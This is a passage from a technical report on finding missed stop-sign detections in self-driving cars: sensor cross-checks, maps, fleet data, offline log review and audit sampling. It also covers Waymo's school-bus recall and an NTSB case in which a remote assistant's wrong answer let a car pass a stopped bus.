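A crosswalk hidden behind a truck and one that a road crew has removed are both missing from a camera image. Lambert and Hays tell them apart with lidar. If the lidar measures something closer to the car than the crosswalk, they leave the crosswalk out of the comparison. This check wouldn't recognize an iced sign as hidden, because the ice lies on the plate and barely changes the measured distance. The program would treat the sign as visible and count it as gone.

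The same measurement could be more useful for checking whether a mapped stop sign is still standing. It probably is if lidar finds a flat plate on a post at the mapped location. A map made of stored lidar points would allow a more exact comparison, but *SceneEdited* (2025) reports that support for updating such maps remains very limited.

Comparing several sources can reveal an error without showing which source is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone studied how to trace such errors. Their approach, as described in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025), is a set of fault diagnostic graphs, which link the results of diagnostic tests to errors in individual parts of a perception system.

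A small example shows what such tests can and can't identify. Suppose a camera, a lidar program and a map each report whether there is a stop sign at an intersection, and a monitor compares the answers in pairs:

| Which source is wrong | Camera and map | Lidar and map | Camera and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | agree |
| Camera | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Lidar | agree | disagree | disagree |
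| Map | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Camera and lidar | disagree | disagree | agree |

If at most one source can be wrong, the monitor can identify it from the pattern of answers. If two can be wrong, the monitor can't distinguish a wrong map from a camera and lidar that have both missed the sign. With yes-or-no answers, identifying up to $t$ wrong sources takes at least $2t + 1$ sources, because the correct ones have to outnumber the wrong ones.

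Thick ice could easily produce the ambiguous pattern because it whitens the sign for the camera and weakens the reflection that would help lidar recognize it. A majority vote would then treat the map as wrong, although it is the only correct source.

In the design that Aslam and colleagues tested on a Volkswagen, an object close to the car counts only if most of the perception models report it. If only one of three models recognized the iced sign, this rule would discard the correct answer. Braking whenever any one source reports a stop sign would be safer, but the car would make more needless stops.

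Han and colleagues try to identify faults without extra sensors. Their program keeps a list of possible faults and predicts how each would affect simple measurements, such as the sharpness of the picture. It then raises the probability of the faults whose predicted effects match what it measures. It can also move the vehicle to get a more informative view. In a simulation of a spacecraft filming an asteroid, every method they compared identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose its own movements identified the mild ones.

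A car could do something similar by slowing down near the suspected sign to give its camera and lidar more time to scan the plate. But the method depends on the assumption that only one fault occurs at a time, which fails when freezing rain coats both the sign and the camera.

### What the road layout suggests

A person on a side road who sees a larger road ahead expects a stop or yield sign before seeing one. In *Seeing What Is Not There*, Sun and Jacobs (2017) trained a network to make similar predictions about curb ramps, the short slopes that let wheelchairs cross a street. They blacked out the ramps in street pictures so that the network had to learn from the surroundings where ramps belong. They trained an improved version to give similar answers with and without the black patch, so that it could scan ordinary pictures. The system reported a missing ramp wherever this network predicted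 one and a separate detector found none.

Sun and Jacobs tested the network on 543 intersections. A reviewer found 27% of the missing ramps by checking 500 reported spots, which took about 20 minutes. In a comparison limited to 255 spots, the network's choices contained about 22 missing ramps, compared with 10 for a simple map of where ramps usually appear in such pictures and 4 for random choices.

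The false reports are more relevant to the missed stop sign. Sun and Jacobs traced 77% of them to errors by the ramp detector, which had presumably overlooked a ramp that was there. An engineer looking for missed detections would want these reports, even though they are useless to a city that wants to build missing ramps.

Clues around the iced sign include the wider crossing road and the stop line. The back of a stop sign facing oncoming traffic may also be visible across the intersection. It has the same octagonal outline and could be free of ice if the wind drove the rain from one side. These clues can't always distinguish a stop from a yield, and some quiet intersections have no signs, so the clues are a better reason to slow down or save a recording than to stop.

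Context can also disappear along with the object. In *COSMO* (2018), researchers removed a fridge from the description of a scene with a table, a chair and a clock, then asked a model what was missing. The model suggested a cabinet, which fit the remaining objects just as well. Similarly, deep snow over the stop line and road edges could make an intersection look like open road.

### Other drivers and pooled reports

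Local drivers remember the stop sign, so ice affects their behavior less than it affects a camera. In the Connecticut count described earlier, about 95% of vehicles stopped or rolled through slowly. If 5% of drivers slow down that much where there is no sign (an invented figure), seeing one car do so multiplies the odds of a sign by about 19. Seeing a car drive straight through divides the odds by about 19, which is misleading if the driver doesn't know the road and can't read the sign through the ice.

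On a quiet side road with 100 vehicles in 12 hours, one passes about every seven minutes, so there is rarely another vehicle to observe. Recorded traces from many days would help. *Inferring Driving Maps by Deep Learning-based Trail Map Extraction* (2025) cites several methods that estimate the lanes of an intersection from the paths of other vehicles. To find a stop sign, a program would also have to determine why vehicles slow down at a given point.

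A fleet can also pool what its cars detect. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated a system in which a car reports a difference from the map, and a server then requests detections from every car that passes through the area. The server groups the detections by sign type and position, and updates the map once the result is good enough. On 1.2 kilometers of city road with 33 signs, the F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to 0.95 with more than 25. In a separate comparison with 50 cars, the best method found 29 of the 33 signs and added two that did not exist.

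The simulation dropped 10% of detections at random, as if a truck had blocked one car's view but not the next car's. Ice on a sign hides it from every car, so on an icy morning 30 cars could all fail to detect it, and the server might delete it from the map. The sign would then be missing from both the camera's detections and the map until enough cars had reported it again.

Pooling data from several drives does correct errors caused by one car's limited view of the road. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that these errors can make a single drive produce false map changes. *CleanMAP* (2025) adds a filter that uses confidence scores to choose which recordings should update lane lines. That filter might not reject drives past the iced sign, since the rest of the picture may be clear. It would be safer to delete a sign only after cars report it missing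 on days with different weather, or after lidar shows that the post is gone.

### When the map lists a sign and the camera finds none

When the map lists a stop sign and the camera finds none, the detector may have missed it, a road crew may have removed it, or the map may have been wrong from the start. The weather has a large effect on which explanation is most likely. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 approaches to mapped stop signs:

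| Conditions | Sign present but missed | Sign removed | Sign wrongly mapped | Chance that the sign is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 | 3 | 1 | 20% |
| After freezing rain | 300 | 3 | 1 | 99% |

Lidar can change the odds further. Suppose it detects a plate 90% of the time when the stop sign is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. If it detects one on an ordinary day, the chance that the stop sign is there rises from 20% to about 82%. The plate could still belong to a different sign, for example if the road crew replaced the stop sign with a yield sign.

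The car does not need to be sure before it stops. Let $p$ be the probability that the sign is there. Using the earlier assumptions, running a real stop sign causes a crash once in 1,000 times, and a needless hard stop causes a rear-end collision once in 50,000. Stopping leads to fewer crashes when

$$\frac{p}{1{,}000} > \frac{1-p}{50{,}000}$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above about 2%. At 20%, driving on would cause one crash in 5,000 such disagreements, and stopping would cause one in 62,500. The comparison leaves out rear-end collisions at real signs, where the car has to stop anyway.

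The threshold rises to about 75% on quiet rural roads, where running the sign causes only one crash in 147,000 times at the rates from Walton and colleagues. On crash counts alone, a car on such a road should drive on in the ordinary-day case and stop after freezing rain. Crash counts probably understate the case for stopping, because side collisions tend to cause worse injuries than rear-end ones. The map also lets the car start braking early and gently, which should make rear-end collisions rarer than the formula assumes.

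Needless stops are also easier to correct than missed ones, because passengers will probably report a car that stops every day at a sign the county has removed, but if the policy is to trust the camera, missed stops may draw no complaints for years.

### Common-cause failures

Checks that seem independent often fail together. Reliability engineers have a simple model for this, in which a fraction $\beta$ of each source's failures comes from a cause that defeats all the sources at once. If each of $n$ sources fails with probability $p$, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

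$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^n$$

Suppose each car misses a sign on 10% of its passes. If the misses were independent, five cars would all miss the same sign once in 100,000. If 5% of the misses come from a cause that affects every car, such as ice, all five miss it about once in 200. Adding more cars barely helps, because with 50 cars the figure is still about one in 200.

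The table shows how each source would probably cope with three situations at the intersection:

| Source | Ice on the sign only | Snow over the sign and the road | New sign under ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored map | lists the sign | lists the sign | no entry |
| Pooled reports from earlier days | include the sign | include the sign | nothing if no car passed before the ice |
| Local drivers | remember the sign | remember the sign | may not know about it |
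| Lidar | finds a plate | finds a plate unless snow buries it | finds a plate it can't identify |
| Road layout | suggests a stop | stop line and road edges hidden | suggests a stop |

Snow can hide the sign and the stop line together, so a program that looks for stop lines is a weak backup for one that looks for signs. Maps, pooled reports and local driving habits all reflect earlier conditions, so none of them can reveal a new sign. A check is therefore most useful if it combines what the car observes now with what it or others recorded earlier.

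In the running example, the county could have put up the sign in the fall, after the last map survey. Ice and an outdated map have unrelated causes, so they should rarely coincide. If the map lacks 1 stop sign in 200 and ice makes the camera miss 3 in 100, both fail on about 1 approach in 6,700. The map then prevents all but 1 in 200 of the misses that ice would otherwise cause. The remaining misses are particularly dangerous, because drivers on the side road may not know about the new sign and drivers on the main road may expect them to stop.

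### The dispute over stored maps

Some researchers want cars to draw their own map as they drive. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes the usual case against stored maps, that people have to mark up roads by hand to the centimeter and that nobody can yet reliably detect every local change. A car that needs a map also can't go where no map exists. Lambert and Hays, who support using maps, admit that an outdated one can lead a car to make confident but incorrect assumptions. Another argument is that a car has to cope with wrong maps anyway, so developers should put their effort into perception that works without a map.

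The main argument for stored maps is that a car that builds its map while driving can't include what it fails to detect. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists perception errors and blocked views among the limits of mapping from a single drive. *PriorDrive* (2024) reports that local maps saved from earlier drives restored hidden map elements. Good perception is also a weak argument against maps for rare conditions, because a car whose detector is good enough to drive without a map on 360 days of the year may still need one on the other five.

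The two designs differ less in practice. In *RTMap*, a car on an unfamiliar road relies on live perception for basic functions such as lane centering. Once many cars have driven the road, their combined map supports higher levels of automation. *M3TR* describes a similar compromise, in which the car uses the parts of an old map that are still correct and detects the rest.

The cost argument against maps is much weaker for stop signs than for lanes. The car needs only the sign's rough position and the direction of traffic it applies to, and an error of a few meters would usually do little harm. An ordinary navigation map could hold that information, or the car could save it from its own earlier drives. If an entry is out of date, the car makes a needless stop. If an entry is missing, the car is no worse off than one without a map, provided developers keep testing the detector with the map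 switched off. Otherwise, a map that usually fills in missed signs can hide the detector's decline.

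## Searching recorded drives for misses afterwards

Once the car has crossed the main road, a warning is too late to help on that trip, but the cameras have recorded the approach. Engineers can still find the missed sign through a log review, a search of recorded drives for errors that nobody noticed at the time. The review can take hours to analyze an approach that lasted a few seconds, and each miss it finds gives engineers a new training example.

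### What hindsight adds

A program that searches a finished recording can use later frames that the car's software didn't have while driving. In the camera image assumed earlier, a stop sign is about 46 pixels wide at 30 meters and about three times as wide at 10 meters. If the ice has left a strip of red uncovered, a detector may recognize the sign at 10 meters, even though that is too late to help the car. The program can then trace the sign back through the earlier frames and mark every frame in which the car missed it.

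Tracing works especially well for objects that don't move. *BeyondSight* (2026) reconstructs the positions of temporarily hidden objects from frames in which they are visible. Its average error was 5 centimeters for stationary objects and about 1.1 meters for objects moving straight ahead.

Offline programs can also use larger models and more computing time. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at Waymo that automatically labels vehicles and pedestrians in lidar recordings. It runs a large detector on ten rotated copies of every frame and links the detections of each object over time. A second set of networks refines each object's box using the whole recording. On a scale of 0 to 100 that combines misses, false alarms and box accuracy, the score for vehicles rose from 74.6 with a single frame to 84.5 with the full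 system. On five recordings that three experienced people labeled again by hand, the system scored 85.4 and the people averaged 86.5.

Much of this gain came from placing boxes more accurately, which is of little use for finding a missed stop sign. Under a stricter standard for box placement, the score rose by 14.5 points instead of 9.9. The refining networks also work only on objects the first detector found in at least one frame, and the system still missed some severely hidden objects.

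*MotionSync* (2026) measures the effect of later frames by running the same tracker with and without them. The researchers trained a detector on 10% of the human labels plus the tracker's automatic labels. The detector scored 3.3 points higher when the tracker had used later frames.

If thick ice covers the whole sign, later frames of the approach only show the same ice from closer up. But after the car crosses the intersection, its rear camera can record the face of the stop sign for oncoming traffic, which may have stayed free of ice. If the recording shows that sign clearly, it is good evidence that the car's own approach had a stop sign too.

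Recordings from later days help even more. Suppose the sign is too new to be on the map, and a car in the fleet first detects it on a mild day after the ice has melted. A program can then list every earlier pass on which no car reported a sign there. Some of those passes will date from before the county installed the sign, so a reviewer has to check the pictures for a post. The rest are misses, found without a better detector. Each car would need to save its position and object list on every drive, which takes far less storage than video. It would also need to save the pictures if engineers want to retrain the detector on them.

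### Contradictions between frames and cameras

Another method is to search for places where the detector's outputs contradict each other. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) tested two kinds of contradiction on recordings of cars.

The first is between successive frames. A tracker follows each detected car from one frame to the next by its appearance. If the tracker still has a car in a frame where the detector reports none, the program records a suspected miss. The second is between two cameras mounted side by side. The program estimates distances from the small shift between the two pictures and uses those distances to transfer each detection from the right picture to the left one. If a transferred box has no matching detection in the left picture, the program also records a suspected miss.

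Trackers drift and distance estimates can be wrong, so many suspected misses are false. Ramanagopal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real misses from false ones using features such as the size of the box and its overlap with other boxes. They trained it on scenes from a video game and tested it on real road recordings. Compared with treating every suspected miss as real, the classifier raised the frame-to-frame method's average precision from 0.87 to 0.94 with the most accurate of three detectors, and from 0.65 to 0.87 with the weakest. A perfect ranking would score 1.

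They also plotted the suspected misses on a map, and several intersections in Oxford had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. For stop signs, a cluster like that could help engineers find a local cause, such as a sign that ices over every winter.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, generalized the idea. A model assertion is a short program that checks a model's output against something that should always hold, for example that a car does not vanish for one frame and then return. Each of theirs took at most 60 lines of code. They checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion by hand:

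| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms that were correct | Would thick ice on a stop sign trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 96% | No, because the sign never appears |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% | No, for the same reason |
| Multibox | Three boxes overlap heavily | 100% | No |
| Agree | Camera and lidar report different objects | 98% | Only if the lidar program recognizes the sign |

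These percentages measure precision, not how many errors the assertions missed, because every case checked had triggered an alarm. The assertions did find errors that a search for low confidence would miss, including some where the detector's confidence was in the top 6%.

These methods are better suited to patchy ice. In one of the government's test drives described earlier, the score for a partly hidden sign collapsed at 10 meters and recovered at 7. A flicker assertion would probably have flagged that drive. Under thick white ice, the detector is consistent because it reports nothing in any frame from either camera. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find an object the detector never detects.

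### Errors in the labels

Human labels are the usual standard for judging a detector, but people also overlook objects. If a labeler misses an iced sign, the detector's miss counts as correct, and training on those labels teaches the next version to treat such signs as background.

Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, built a program called Fixy to find objects missing from the labels. It runs a separate detector over recordings that people have already labeled, links the detections into tracks, and discards every track that matches a human label. It then ranks the remaining tracks by how plausible they are as real objects. From existing labels it learns how common each size and speed is for each type of object, and it averages the logarithms of those likelihoods. In an example with two frames, likelihoods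 of 0.37 and 0.39 for a truck's size and 0.21 for its speed give

$$\frac{\ln 0.37 + \ln 0.39 + \ln 0.21}{3} \approx -1.17$$

A track with a higher score goes nearer the top of the list that a human auditor checks.

To measure Fixy's detection rate, the researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labelers had missed. Fixy had ranked 18 of them, or 75%, among its top ten suspects for each type of object. Even if the scene was typical, with only 24 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 90%. In a public dataset, a commercial vendor had missed objects in 32 of 46 scenes.

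Fixy also found a motorcycle that both the vendor and the company's own auditors had overlooked. It was close to the car but visible for less than a second. A person reviewing the approach to the iced sign could also miss it, especially if the sign is white against snow. A picture of the same intersection on a clear day would help reviewers notice the sign.

### Checking recordings against traffic rules

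Another approach searches for what the car did wrong and ignores how well it perceived the scene. Researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that a program can check them against a recording. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) splits each rule into a premise about the situation and a conclusion about what the driver must do. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) applies temporal logic to the British rule for stop signs. A simplified version, which leaves out the wait for a gap in traffic, is

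$$\Box\,\big(\text{approach} \Rightarrow (\neg\,\text{enter}\;\,\mathsf{U}\;\,\text{stop})\big)$$

"Approach" is the moment the car comes within, say, 50 meters of a stop sign that applies to it. The box means "always", the arrow "implies", $\neg$ "not" and $\mathsf{U}$ "until". The rule requires that whenever the car approaches a stop sign, it does not enter the intersection until it has stopped.

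If the premise is false, the rule counts as satisfied. A checker that takes the premise from the car's own object list finds no stop sign at the iced intersection, so it reports no violation. It must get the locations of signs from another source, such as a map or the fleet's later detections. It then needs only the car's position and speed to check whether the car stopped.

Speed at a stop sign is more informative for an automated car than for a human driver. People roll through signs they have seen, but software that has detected a stop sign normally stops, so crossing at 30 miles per hour where the map shows one strongly suggests a miss or an outdated map. With the last section's invented figures for ordinary days, one in five flagged recordings would show a real miss. The alarm in the running example, which relied on the detector's internal activity, was right once in 125 times.

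The rule should require a stop near the line with nobody in front, because a halt behind another car can hide a miss.

Published tests of such checkers are modest. *Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (Nour, 2021) checked individual vehicles on a simulated highway after the fact and could tell which ones broke the rules. A real recording would also have position errors and missing data.

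### Searching by description

Engineers used to write a separate query or rule for each kind of event, as *SMc2f* (2026) describes. Newer systems accept a sentence such as "car turning left in front of us" and return matching recordings.

Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025), in *RefAV*, built a test with 10,000 such descriptions for 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds. They scored methods from 0 to 100 on finding the right objects at the right times. Two existing models that connect pictures with text scored 4 and 17. A crude method that kept every object of the named type, whatever it was doing, scored 19. In the best of their own methods, a language model wrote a small program from building blocks such as "turning" or "changing lanes", and the program filtered tracks from an offline detector. This method scored 50 with those tracks and 65 with tracks that people had labeled.

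When it only had to decide whether a recording contained the described event, the same method was right 72% of the time, averaged over recordings with and without the event. Guessing would give 50%. If it were equally accurate in both groups, a search for missed stop signs would select recordings that contained misses only about 2.6 times as often as randomly chosen ones. The method also failed on descriptions of weather and lighting because none of its building blocks covered them, so it couldn't search for icy mornings unless engineers added weather data.

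Its dependence on tracks is a bigger obstacle. A search for "a car that drives past a stop sign without stopping" finds nothing if the offline detector also missed the sign. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) notes that tracks may lack detections and adds checks in which a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, examines the images themselves. Engineers could give such a model one picture of each intersection and ask whether any post there might hold a covered stop sign.

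It is uncertain how well this would work. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that small models matched people at recognizing traffic signs but sometimes missed a pedestrian less than 20 meters away. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) tested more than 25 models on sequences of driving pictures. The best family of models averaged about 53%, though people did not do much better.

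In one test from *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 25.5 on clean pictures and 21.5 on pictures with artificial snow, while people scored 66.7 on both. Given only the text of the question, the model scored 24.0, so it apparently got little even from the clean pictures. Newer models probably do better, but a developer should compare a model's answers with and without pictures of iced signs before relying on it. If the model reports a covered sign just as often without the picture, its answers are guesses about what intersections usually contain.

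### What Tesla and Waymo describe

Tesla has described searching for a problem much like the iced sign. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* retells an account by Andrej Karpathy, who then led the company's AI work, of how Tesla looked for stop signs partly hidden by leaves. Engineers knew the software had trouble with these signs partly because the boxes around them flickered. They trained a model on the few examples they had and sent it to customers' cars to collect similar pictures, and the cars sent back tens of thousands. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Fast Tracking Full Self-Driving Development With Advanced Neural Net Training Techniques* (2020) also reports that Tesla requested images of stop signs and likely stop signs from its cars, and gives the sample size as about 10,000.

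A program that selects recordings this way is called a trigger. According to Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that summarized a later talk by Karpathy, Tesla used more than 200 triggers. The recordings were then labeled by people and by neural networks that were too slow to use in the car, and the collection grew to a million ten-second videos.

The method finds more examples of a known problem but does little to reveal an unknown one. InsideEVs, a car news site, says the cycle starts when engineers notice that the network is "misbehaving". When leaves partly cover a stop sign, the detection box flickers and somebody notices. Under thick ice there may be no box, and engineers can't train a trigger to find more pictures without a first set. They could get that set by photographing iced signs on a cold morning, as in the test proposed earlier.

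Tesla also tests software in shadow mode, in which a new version runs in the car without controlling it. Engineers can compare its predictions with what happens or with what the human driver does. For the iced sign, shadow mode is more promising than waiting for a driver to take over. A local driver who remembers the sign will stop there while the shadow software predicts no stop, and that disagreement can trigger a recording. Drivers also stop for traffic, pedestrians and passengers, so the trigger should fire only if the road ahead was clear and several drivers stopped at the same place. A driverless car has no human driver to compare against, and the comparison also fails if the driver doesn't know about the sign.

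Waymo, whose cars have no human driver to compare the software with, uses a program it calls the Critic. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the Critic analyzes recorded drives and flags poor driving. Engineers generate better behavior for those situations, train the driving software on it and test the result in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and covers compliance with traffic law. Waymo also finds problems through reports from riders and communities.

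If the Critic really examines every mile, it avoids the main weakness of triggers and also covers the empty intersection where nobody honked. But according to the 2025 post, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all build on the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and it probably does let an improvement in one part benefit the others, but it could also make them share errors. Waymo itself warns that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". If the common model doesn't recognize a white octagon as a stop sign, the Critic may approve a drive straight past it, and the simulator may never produce such a sign.

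Waymo's other defenses are the detailed maps its cars carry and, presumably, the Critic's ability to use hindsight. Neither post gives the share of known errors that the Critic finds, so it is unknown how much these defenses help with covered signs. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, describes the earlier post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets, so the post is unlikely to discuss weaknesses at length. Waymo could resolve much of this doubt by having outsiders insert known misses into the recordings and publishing the results.

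### Triggered recordings and random audits

A car can't send every recording to its maker. At the data rate of 33.3 gigabytes per kilometer cited earlier, a million miles would produce about 54 petabytes. The car uses triggers to select what to keep, so a miss that sets off no trigger may be overwritten before anyone looks for it.

Triggered recordings also can't show how often the car misses signs. If a fleet sends back 500 misses in one year and 250 in the next, the detector may have improved, or the trigger may have become worse at finding its errors. Random selection doesn't fix this if it happens after the trigger has filtered the data. In 2020, Kang and colleagues reserved 25% of their labeling budget for random picks, but they picked only from data that an assertion had already flagged.

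A random audit samples recordings from all approaches, flagged or not, but it takes a lot of reviewing time when misses are rare. If the car misses 1 sign in 10,000, then by the rule of three, reviewers need to check about 30,000 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. At a minute each, that takes 500 hours.

A stratified audit divides the approaches into groups and samples each one separately. If the miss rate on icy days is 1 in 100, reviewers need only about 300 approaches from those days, or five hours of work. The next table assumes that icy days account for 0.5% of all approaches:

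| Group | Share of approaches | Miss rate | Share of all misses | Approaches for a 95% chance of seeing a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy days | 0.5% | 1 in 100 | about half | 300 |
| All other days | 99.5% | 1 in 20,000 | about half | 60,000 |
| Everything together | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | all | 30,000 |

Reviewers who audit only icy days find misses a hundred times faster than with a random sample, but they learn nothing about the half of the misses that happen on other days. This method also requires knowing in advance that ice is a problem. Weather records make icy days easy to select, but nobody would think to set up a group for a cause they don't suspect. Some of the budget should therefore go to reviewing stop-sign approaches chosen entirely at random.

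Triggers and random audits work well together. The alarm in the running example would flag about 2,000 approaches a day in a fleet of 10,000 cars, including 16 of the day's 20 misses. Suppose the cars also save a random 1% of the 198,000 approaches that raise no alarm. Reviewers would then have roughly twice as much work and find one more miss about every 25 days. But that miss would represent about 100 that the alarm can't find. It may be more useful than the 400 flagged misses from the same 25 days to engineers trying to discover what their alarm overlooks.

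An audit can miss signs too. If reviewers overlook one missed sign in five, they need 375 icy approaches instead of 300. If engineers compile the list of approaches from signs the fleet has detected, the audit can't find a sign that no car has ever detected. Sampling from all intersections avoids this, though many of them will have no stop sign.

### Estimating how many misses remain

Two imperfect searches can give an estimate of how many misses neither one found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

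Suppose method A, such as a flicker search, finds 40 missed signs in a set of recordings. Method B, perhaps a comparison of camera and lidar, finds 30 in the same set, and 12 signs are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all misses, then its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

$$N \approx \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of misses each method found, and $m$ is the number found by both. Together the two methods found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different misses, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. Because the counts are small, sampling error alone means the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

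The estimate assumes that a miss on A's list is no more likely to be on B's list than any other miss. Ice breaks that assumption. Suppose there are really 200 misses, and in 100 of them thick ice hides the sign so completely that neither method can find it. The methods search the other 100 as before and produce the same counts of 40, 30 and 12. The formula again gives 100, but 142 misses remain unseen instead of 42, and the error can't be detected from the three counts.

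The results of Ramanagopal and colleagues show how this could happen. On real road recordings, their frame-to-frame method flagged 1,335 suspected errors and their two-camera method 1,509, with 493 in common. The researchers took the small overlap as a sign that the methods complement each other. The formula would put the total at about 4,090, of which the methods together found 2,351. The estimate leaves out every car the detector never detected at all, because neither method can flag one. It also includes some false suspicions, which would push it up.

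Methods that specialize in different cases can make the estimate too high. If A found only signs hidden by leaves and B found only signs hidden by ice, almost no signs would be found by both, and the formula would give a very large total. Engineers who don't know how the two methods are related can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

A search that relies on the sign's appearance works best alongside one that doesn't, such as a check of the car's speed at places where the fleet detected a stop sign in better weather. Ice on the sign has little effect on that check. Engineers can also test both methods on approaches to signs they have iced over themselves. If neither method finds any of 20 such approaches, the rule of three suggests that each finds fewer than about 15% of approaches to iced signs, and an estimate of 42 remaining misses gives almost no information about those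 signs.

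## Deployed vehicles: errors found before, or without, a crash

Robotaxi companies and regulators have published records of several software errors that people noticed without a collision. We can work out from these records who noticed each error, how long it took and how often the error had happened by then. In several cases the car had detected what it needed to and then made a bad decision, so the records are better evidence of how people discover errors than of how detectors fail on an iced sign.

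### Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out an arm with a small stop sign. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove past them while the arm was still out, without hitting anyone.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the error to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software classified some cars that were yielding to a school bus as blocking it, and those cars drove on to make room.

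This was a planning error. The car had detected the bus and begun to yield to it, so a check for missing objects would presumably have found nothing wrong.

Waymo's field monitoring found the first known event on September 22, about a week after the broad deployment. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. It received no citation. Waymo recognized only later that the event belonged to a pattern. In October, its engineers investigated why the cars were passing school buses more often than before and identified the faulty logic. A safety committee decided on October 30 to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo began installing it 44 days after the first known event, on November 5, and finished on November 17. Police and other authorities had meanwhile issued 12 citations for this behavior.

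Catching an event that caused no crash and no citation is a good result for the monitoring, but this event was probably easier to detect than a missed stop sign under ice would be. Waymo doesn't describe its method. However, a program can search for cars that move off in front of an extended stop arm only if the recordings list the arm, and they may not list a sign that the car missed.

People outside Waymo also noticed the errors. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video in September of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees safety recalls, opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report about an Atlanta event. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around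 a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. This happened on September 22, the date of Waymo's first known event. Neither document identifies the two events as the same, and the descriptions differ: the car in NHTSA's description stopped, while the car in Waymo's first known event only slowed to 5 miles per hour.

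The school district in Austin, Texas, was a third observer and had documented 19 passes by late November. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a safety recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A safety recall is a manufacturer's formal filing that a vehicle or its software has a safety defect. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall, and the filing covered 3,067 driving systems. The engineers had already corrected the software by then, so the outside pressure could have influenced only the decision to file.

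Waymo's account of the cause may be incomplete. Atlanta's schools had counted six passes since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but Waymo says the behavior appeared only with the August release. If the schools' dates are right, either at least one earlier pass had a different cause or the behavior began before that release. Either way, field monitoring had apparently not led to a correction over the summer.

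### The remote assistant who answered "No"

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after a fix meant to prevent this. The best-documented case appears in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

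The software's tentative assessment was correct, but the remote person it asked for help gave the wrong answer. The failure was therefore not a missed detection, and it shows that remote assistance can introduce errors. The NTSB has not yet explained why the person answered incorrectly.

Other drivers would also have misled the car. Four passenger vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo car was stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. A program that infers stop signs from other drivers' behavior would have counted all five as evidence that no stop was necessary.

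The assistant's answer could also become a wrong label. If engineers retrain the software on such answers, the next version may learn that a bus with flashing lights and extended arms has no active signals. Reviewers would have to compare remote assistants' answers with the pictures, including those that drew no complaint.

Investigators could reconstruct the event because the bus had several outside cameras, including stop-arm cameras, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop. These cameras record a violation even if the passing car detects nothing and no one is in the road. An ordinary stop sign has no camera, so the county would have to install one at the intersection to learn that the car in the running example had crossed without stopping.

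### School-bus passes after the fix

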